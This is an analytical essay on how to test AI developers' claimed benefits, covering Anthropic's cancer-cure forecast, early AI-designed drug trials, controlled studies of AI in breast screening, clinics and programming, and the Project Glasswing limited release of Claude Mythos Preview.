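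In a letter to investors, Anthropic's seven founders say they expect AI to speed up biology and medicine so much that it could cure diseases people have suffered from for millennia (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*). They also say that Anthropic already works with drug companies, and that its tools can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That saving is easy to check, but it is small compared with the time needed to develop a drug. If a drug takes ten years to develop and the report takes three months, writing the report instantly saves 2.5 per cent of the time. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) reprints a passage from the letter in which the founders credit Anthropic's model, Claude, with discovering a "molecular machine" that might one day help with gene editing.

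Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied that AI can help treat these diseases but that curing them all in ten years is impossible. Guzmán's *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción* reports that he said it was unclear whether people like Amodei knew so little about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reports that critics, including the cardiologist Eric Topol, say current models lack the deep understanding of biological causes that cures require.

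Drug makers were also doubtful. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, thought the prediction "not likely" to come true, because biology is still largely unmapped and human trials take so long. He thought this even though his company gives its employees access to Claude. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called such timelines "complete BS". By his account, Vertex tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own (Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*). That is a demanding test, since most compounds chosen by human chemists also fail.

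Amodei has been more careful elsewhere. His 2024 essay made the timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for the four diseases, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). In July 2026 he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year (International Business Times UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*). Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document for investors, also warns that the company cannot promise its "expected positive impact" will happen, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. Prospectuses routinely contain such warnings, so this one doesn't show that Anthropic doubts its impact. The essay's condition matters more, because if the decade begins when powerful AI arrives, rather than in November 2026, the forecast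 can't fail until people agree that powerful AI has arrived.

One measure of "relics of the past" is Amodei's earlier prediction of a 95 per cent cut in cancer mortality. To achieve that in ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26 per cent a year. In the United States it fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, or 1.3 per cent a year. Kelsey Piper, a writer at The Argument, expects progress against cancer to continue at roughly the pace of the last 40 years, according to a summary of a debate in Slow Boring, an online newsletter. At the American rate, mortality would fall by about 12 per cent in a decade. The forecasts are so far apart that mortality figures could show which is closer well before 2036, unless all the cures arrive near the end of that period.

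### From a target to a patient

A new drug usually begins with a target, often a protein whose activity researchers want to change. They then design a molecule that changes it, test the molecule in animals and people, and ask a regulator for approval. Once approved, the drug still has to reach patients.

The evidence for AI is best at the beginning of this chain. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could explain the difference. Another company, Recursion, dropped a drug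 for a brain disease in 2025 because early signs of benefit had not lasted.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 molecules that had finished phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 had succeeded, a better record than the industry's. In phase 2, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, four out of ten had succeeded, which is about normal. AI may therefore be helping chemists design safer molecules without yet helping biologists choose better targets. But with only ten drugs, the true success rate in phase 2 could be from about 12 to 74 per cent.

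Large phase 3 trials provide the strongest evidence that a drug works, and few drugs that could be called AI-designed have reached them. Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. According to NDTV, no AI-designed drug has yet been fully adopted in clinical practice.

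Speeding up the early steps has a limited effect on total development time. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, three of them to find the target and design the molecule. If AI does those two steps ten times faster, the total falls only to 9.3 years. Kalinic also cites a social media user's calculation that the 20 most recently approved American drugs took an average of 14 years from their first human test. At that pace, a drug that entered trials today would reach the market in about 2040.

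In his essay, Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug could be tested quickly, as the Covid-19 vaccines were. Statistics supports this, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But a larger effect doesn't always make a trial shorter. If a treatment is meant to keep healthy people free of Alzheimer's for ten years, nobody can confirm after one year that it does.

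Even after a treatment is approved, it may not reach the people who need it. Modern pills cure hepatitis C in more than nine out of ten patients, and the first of them reached the market in 2013. The World Health Organization estimates that in 2022, 50 million people still had the disease and about 240,000 died of it. Many of them had never been diagnosed. If an AI found a cure for cancer, that alone would not make the cure available to patients in poor countries.

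### What the controlled studies found

Researchers have measured some benefits of AI by comparing people who had the tool with people who didn't. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women who came for breast screening into two groups. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI scored each scan for risk and one radiologist read it, with a second radiologist usually reading only the high-risk scans. The results were published in stages up to January 2026.

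*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits. OpenAI helped run the study, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured what happened when programmers used AI, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

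| Study | Early result | Result closer to what people want |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI; 44% less scan reading | 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, against 1.76; could be chance |
| Nairobi clinics | 16% fewer diagnostic errors; 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% of patients did not feel better, against 4.3%; could be chance |
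| Programmers | Up to 180% more coding activity | 30% more software releases, with no matching rise in downloads |

In all three studies, the effect is clearest in the early result. The Swedish trial mainly tested whether screening with AI was at least as good as ordinary screening. It was, and it required far less work from radiologists. A country that is short of radiologists gains a good deal from that, whether or not more women survive.

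The software figures are less favorable to AI. Measuring only coding activity could overstate the rise in releases sixfold. One likely explanation is the chain of tasks that Jones describes. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because an update might make a program safer without attracting new users. But if the promised benefit is better software for the public, the number of lines programmers write is poor evidence of it.

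### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. This is probably the "molecular machine" in the founders' letter. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

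Both accounts could be true, since an AI can add a step to work that other people have nearly finished. The benefit depends on how large that step was. Claude's contribution was worth three months if the Copenhagen group would have finished in that time without it, and much more if the group was stuck.

Dated records of what the scientists knew, what they told Claude and what Claude then proposed would help settle this. A fairer test would be to give the model only the published literature and check whether it still proposed the same system. Neither would show a benefit to patients. The letter says only that the discovery "might have the potential" to become a useful tool, so the enzyme system is still at the earliest stage between discovery and patient benefit.

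### How could a developer make its promise testable?

Anthropic could make Amodei's forecast partly testable before 2036 by naming results that should appear earlier if the forecast is right, with a date and a number for each. The most useful results would be those on which an optimist and a sceptic would make different predictions.

Suppose a reader gives the forecast a 10 per cent chance of being right. Anthropic predicts that, by the end of 2029, at least 60 per cent of AI-designed drugs will succeed in phase 2. The reader thinks that result is 80 per cent likely if the forecast is right and 20 per cent likely if it is wrong. Her confidence in the forecast should then rise to about 31 per cent if the result occurs and fall below 3 per cent if it doesn't. Another high score on a biology exam would barely change her confidence, because she expects one whether or not the forecast is right.

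A developer could test the benefits that come from using a model through a limited release. For example, it could invite hospitals to apply, give half of them access at random, and give the rest access six months later. Results at the waiting hospitals would show what would have happened without the model. Without random selection, keen, well-run hospitals would get the model first, and they might have improved anyway.

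The release also needs an end date. Without one, the developer can let a trial turn into a full release by doing nothing, and people soon become unwilling to give the tool up. METR encountered this reluctance when it tried to repeat an experiment from early 2025. In the original experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. In the repeat, which used newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the results hard to interpret.

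The first METR experiment also showed the need to measure the benefit instead of asking users about it. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have since improved a great deal, so the slowdown is out of date, but people can still misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Developers have their own reasons to conclude that a test succeeded. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. The company's founders admit in their letter that encouraging AI's good effects on society and guarding against its bad ones is partly in tension with the incentives of a for-profit company. An outside body should therefore collect the results, and the developer should agree beforehand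 to let it publish them whatever they are.

Finally, the developer must say what it will do if the model misses its targets. Accelerated drug approval has often failed at this step, leaving drugs on sale long after the promised proof was due. An AI model is easier to withdraw than a drug if the company runs it on its own computers, because the company can switch off access in a day. It could also write contracts that end access automatically unless the outside body confirms the benefit. It can't cut off access to a model whose files people have downloaded.

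### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had some of these features. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave the model to organisations that maintain or protect important software, including Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike, rather than selling it widely. The aim was to let these organisations repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

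Anthropic also stood to gain. It paid the first $100 million of the project's costs, but planned to charge participants five times the price of its previous model afterwards. Mint notes that the company had built and tested the model itself, and would profit if people thought it was brilliant. But Google, a competitor, also took part, which suggests that the danger was real.

At the project's launch, Anthropic said that Mythos had already found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla provided better evidence later in April, when it said that the new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. It rated 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla's engineers had to examine and fix each flaw, so they had little reason to count any that weren't real. An earlier Claude model, which anyone could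 buy, had found 22 in two weeks. The two searches were not equally thorough, so the new model's advantage may be smaller than it appears from these counts.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were unrepaired. Even a long list of repairs doesn't show how many flaws attackers could still find.

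Defenders can estimate how many serious flaws a program has with a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose defenders using Mythos find 200 flaws, and a separate team using other methods finds 50. If 40 of the 50 are already on the defenders' list, the defenders have probably found about four-fifths of all the flaws, which puts the total near 250. If only five are on the list, they have probably found a tenth, and the total is near 2,000. Repairing the 200 flaws would leave attackers about 50 to find in the first case, but about 1,800 in the second, so the repairs would hardly matter there. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but it is a better measure of safety than the number of repairs.

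Glasswing was an incomplete test of benefit. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days but didn't say in its announcement what result would count as failure. It chose participants for their importance, which was sensible for defence but left no comparable group without the model. In June, before the 90 days were over, it released a newer model, Fable 5, to the public. Glasswing gives good evidence that a restricted model can help defenders find flaws. To learn whether the project led to fewer successful attacks, somebody would have to compare attacks on similar software inside and outside it. Anthropic could have made this possible by choosing some of the smaller open-source projects at random.

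### When a limited release can't give the answer

Some benefits are too rare to show up among a few thousand users. Suppose a disease kills one in 1,000 people during a trial, and an AI tool would cut those deaths by a fifth. Researchers would need about 350,000 people in each group, by the usual formula, for a good chance of detecting the difference. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 in each, enough to show that AI helped radiologists find more cancers but far too few to detect an effect like this on deaths. A developer could fairly say that such a benefit is real and that only a wide release would reveal it, but it would still need good intermediate results because it could say the same of a tool with no benefit.

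Other benefits come partly from wide access. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has described a man who used ChatGPT while seeking treatment for his dog's cancer. According to Slow Boring, the chatbot helped him find people and techniques that extended the dog's life, though it didn't make the drug or cure the dog. A release limited to hospitals wouldn't have reached him. One story can't show how often this happens, but a developer could look for such cases among a random sample of the public.

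A trial can also cause the harm it is meant to guard against, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Outsiders can also gain access to a limited release. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few unauthorised people had used Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers. If each of 50 participants has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent. Anthropic could cut off an intruder who was only using the model, but it could not have recovered the model's files if someone had stolen them. So when the possible harm is irreversible, a developer needs a convincing safety argument before it starts even a small trial.

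A benefit can also be real and well measured without depending on the release the developer wants to defend. The Swedish program only reads mammograms. The Nairobi clinics used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. Rentosertib was already in human trials in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. None of these results justifies releasing a more dangerous model, because people can have the same benefits without it.

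As with risky pathogen research, it is fair to compare a new model's benefits with those of the best safer alternative. Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis in 70 per cent of difficult cases on their own, 82 per cent with last year's model and 84 per cent with the new one. The new model's added benefit is two percentage points, rather than the fourteen-point gain over doctors working alone. That benefit may still be worth having, but it has to outweigh any extra risk from the new model.

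The cures Amodei predicts are a harder case because he expects them to come from systems far more capable than today's. Slow Boring contrasts this with the approach of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who hopes that specialised tools such as AlphaFold will gradually lead to treatments. Amodei's approach relies on models training better models until one can solve almost anything. If only that approach can produce the cures, they depend on building very powerful AI, but perhaps not on releasing it, since a company could publish only the drug designs.

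A developer might answer that it needs the income from public releases to pay for the research. This argument has some merit. In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, an analyst said that coding is Anthropic's best-proven business and that the company hasn't yet worked out how to make its life sciences work lucrative. But if the release helps the search for a cure by funding it, the developer should say how much of the income goes to that search and whether a safer product could have earned it.
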